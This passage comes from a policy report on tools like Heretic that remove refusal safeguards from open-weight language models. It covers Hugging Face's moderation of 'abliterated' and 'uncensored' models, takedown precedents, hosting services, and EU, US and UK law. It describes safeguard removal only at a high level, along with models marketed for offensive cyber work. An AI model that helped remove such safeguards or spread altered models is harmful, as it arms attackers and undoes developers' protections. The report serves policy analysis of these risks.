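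If GitHub banned removal tools, most technicians could download them elsewhere. Each release of Heretic takes up 200 to 300 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Its developer, Weidmann, is working to keep the tool available even if platforms take down altered models, according to the NPR report that Michigan Public carried. In a public discussion, the Heretic Project rated its own resilience as poor. A second copy of the code was in Germany, but contributors couldn't work on it there. The project has since also put its releases on a peer-to-peer network, where no single company can delete them.

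Maintenance of the tool is easier to disrupt than access to it. Weidmann wrote in the same discussion that only he could approve changes and that contributors coordinated mainly through GitHub and one chat service. A ban would interrupt that work, and without updates the technician could alter only older models. Security testers and researchers would also lose the updates, though many of them could write their own.

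### Hugging Face's policy and practice

Hugging Face also judges content largely by its purpose. Its policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, as quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The policy also prohibits content meant to generate malicious code.

A stricter clause, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires uploaders to take appropriate steps beforehand to minimise the risk that someone uses their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". The clause may apply only to users in Australia. Taken literally, it would be hard to reconcile with publishing a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals.

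Hugging Face can delete a model, restrict access to it or suspend the account. According to ConductAtlas, it can also "unrank" content, a milder sanction that presumably makes a model less prominent on the site. Unranking would suit altered models quite well, because a researcher with a link could still get the file, while a beginner browsing the most popular models would be less likely to find it.

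In November 2026, the AI publication Transformer investigated how Hugging Face applies these rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models tagged with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In early October it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for "offensive cyber". The same maker still had another on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts offered models marketed for offensive cybersecurity, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware.

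Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed one model and left similar ones. The obvious difference between the same maker's two versions of GLM-5.3 is their names. If the name was the reason, a producer can comply by changing the description without making the model any less capable of helping an attacker. A rule about marketing still has some effect on beginners, who have little except descriptions to go by.

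Hugging Face has long acknowledged that models are difficult to moderate. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* attributes this partly to how fast the technology changes and how varied a model's output can be. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule, but a model may produce a short story for one person and malware for the next. The reporting process may also put people off. The company's *Moderation* page explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion, so anyone who objects has to do so in front of the model's maker.

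Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but this is different from distributing the resulting models to everyone. Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether the site should allow such models.

A much larger company may soon make these decisions. According to *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026), Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia promised to keep the site open to models and hardware from any company, and said it could help improve safety and model evaluation. It can afford more moderators, but it also sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason not to discourage their use. Yildirim notes that some developers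 may miss the site's neutrality. Earlier in the year, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it did not want a single dominant investor.

### Do takedowns work once copies exist?

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with Heretic 13 million times, a figure that presumably includes many repeat downloads. Deleting the originals now would not affect those copies.

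The closest precedent is a ban on image models of real people, which the sharing site Civitai announced in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Civitai gave the makers a short time before removing the models. Users organised on a chat service, saved the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still there more than a week after that report.

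Cases like this may not show that takedowns fail, although people usually cite them for that purpose. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, so the 5,000 that appeared on Hugging Face were equivalent to about a seventh of that number. The two counts don't cover quite the same models, and others surely went elsewhere. Still, a model that survives on an obscure site or a private drive is harder for a beginner to find. The advance notice also gave users time to organise, which they would not have had if the removal had been unannounced.

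A legal notice from Meta had a similarly mixed result. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarises a post by the project, Heretic's developers removed the altered Llama models from the accounts they controlled. Meta could not use the notice to make other people delete their altered models, and the project responded by putting its code on more sites. Meta presumably relied on its licence, which restricts how people may use Llama. Few other model developers could do the same, because many open models have much more permissive licences. OpenAI's licence for gpt-oss, for example, lets anyone modify the model and share the result.

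Hugging Face has acted quickly when a model endangered the person who downloaded it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site in late November and found five containing a hidden program that could take over a Windows computer. Two of them were advertised as "uncensored". Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 28, within a week of those two being uploaded, but a copy of one remained on another site. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times in total.

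This precedent weakens the case for a general ban on altered models. Hugging Face scans its files for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. If a ban pushed users to less careful sites, they would run a greater risk of infection, including the security teams and novelists. That risk might also deter some criminals, but relying on it would be a poor way to protect the public.

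The argument that copies make removal pointless is stronger for small models and the tools themselves than for very large models. A model with 700 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per weight, so serving a thousand downloads means sending 350 terabytes. Volunteers could do that, but it is much harder than sharing a 300-kilobyte program. Because nearly all the models were on Hugging Face, the Heretic Project rated access to them as one of its two weakest areas, along with its community channels.

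Copies also go out of date. If takedowns delayed altered versions of new releases, people without the skill to make their own would have to keep using the weaker models they already had in the meantime.

### Are there narrower targets?

Redistributors look like an easier target than producers, since three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. Hugging Face could ask those three to stop compressing altered models, or to attach the same access conditions as the original model. It could also find many copies automatically, because model pages often list the model each copy was made from. Lin and colleagues used this kind of information to identify thousands of uncensored models.

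But redistributors are easy to replace. Compressing a model is routine and partly automated, and the software is free. Somebody who found only the full-sized file would need to learn one more program, which the technician could do but the office worker probably couldn't. If Hugging Face penalised the busiest accounts as a whole, it would also hurt people who use ordinary models, since at least one of those accounts converts models of every kind.

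Hosting services are harder to replace because they need expensive hardware, customers and a way to take payments. They can check who their customers are, keep records and close accounts. Governments or payment companies can press them to do so, as payment companies did with Civitai. A customer who lost access to an altered version of a very large model would need the hardware and engineering skill to run it themselves. For an office worker, that is a much bigger obstacle than losing a download page.

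Closing these services would hurt legitimate users. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, 2026) describes the Palo Alto start-up's service as both a help to security teams and a new risk of misuse. Identity checks would preserve more of the benefit than closure. An established security company can easily prove who it is, though an independent researcher may find it harder. A seller in a country with lax enforcement could ignore the checks, and police action against booters suggests that some closed services would soon return.

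Makers of fine-tuning toolkits can do the least about deliberate removal. They could add examples of refusals to the training data by default, as Qi and colleagues suggested, or test the finished model and warn the user if its safeguard has weakened. Either measure would help the teacher who weakens a safeguard by accident. But the software is open source and runs on the user's own machine, so anyone who wants to remove a safeguard could switch these measures off, or ask a coding assistant to do it. A check that blocked suspicious training data would also obstruct companies that need examples of abuse to train models to recognise it.

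### What EU and US law ask of developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts most open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not the most powerful ones, generally those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of these powerful models, open or not, must also assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack and report incidents.

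A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Under it, developers of those powerful models should use safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. Technical defences are still immature, so a developer of open weights would have trouble meeting that standard with refusal training alone.

Somebody who modifies a model can also become its legal provider, with duties covering the modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. Training OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of graphics-card time, so somebody modifying it would need to use about 700,000 hours to reach the threshold. Young's slowest abliteration took less than two hours, on a much smaller model.

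The threshold is a sensible way to spare small businesses from heavy regulation when they adapt a model to their products. But it also leaves out practically everyone who removes a safeguard, because it is based on computing power, and neither abliteration nor a short training run needs much. It does not depend on the modifier's skill or intentions.

In an executive order on June 2, 2026, US President Trump directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities, which determines whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Such a review could show the government that an open-weight model would be dangerous without its refusals. But developers can decline to take part, and the review happens before anyone outside the company has altered the model.

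A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Counterterrorism specialists have proposed that developers should also try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. This would cost a large company little, and regulators would learn how much protection a model's refusals provide.

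California came closer to regulating the consequences of removal. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from altered versions as well as the originals, but the governor vetoed it. A law like that would give developers some responsibility for removal, though they might well respond by not releasing their best models.

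Members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of altered models in late April 2026, according to Michigan Public. One of them, Andy Ogles, said it was frightening how "readily available" the software was. No bill aimed specifically at removal tools appears to have followed.

### Could a law ban the tools themselves?

Some laws ban tools made for a particular harm. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program or file "made or adapted" to create images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition works because creating such images is already a crime, so a tool made for that purpose has almost no innocent use. It can cover an image model fine-tuned to create them without criminalising everyone who has an ordinary image generator.

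Heretic is fairly easy to define because it has one main function. But removing a refusal isn't a crime, and people do it for reasons that range from testing defences to planning violence. To ban such tools, a legislature would have to decide that the function itself is too dangerous, as the US Congress did with software for breaking copy protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans tools that are primarily designed for that purpose, have little other commercial use or are marketed for it. A similar law on removing refusals would probably cover Heretic. It might also cover the notebook that Arditi and colleagues published with their research, unless it exempted research, but an exemption would give toolmakers an incentive to describe their work as research. Opponents could also challenge the law on free speech grounds, since US courts have sometimes treated source code as protected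 speech.

General toolkits are harder to define because removing safeguards is only one of their many uses, and the software works the same way for all of them. A ban broad enough to cover these toolkits would outlaw most fine-tuning. A narrower law could target the training examples, but developers also use sets of harmful requests with answers to train filters.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool intending that someone will use it to commit a computer crime, or believing that this is likely. Because the offence depends on the supplier's state of mind, security companies can share the same software that would get a criminal supplier prosecuted. Under a similar rule for removal tools, it would be far easier to prosecute a person who helps a fraudster on a forum than a developer who publishes a general program for thousands of strangers. It seems fair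 to treat them differently, but the developer's program would stay online.
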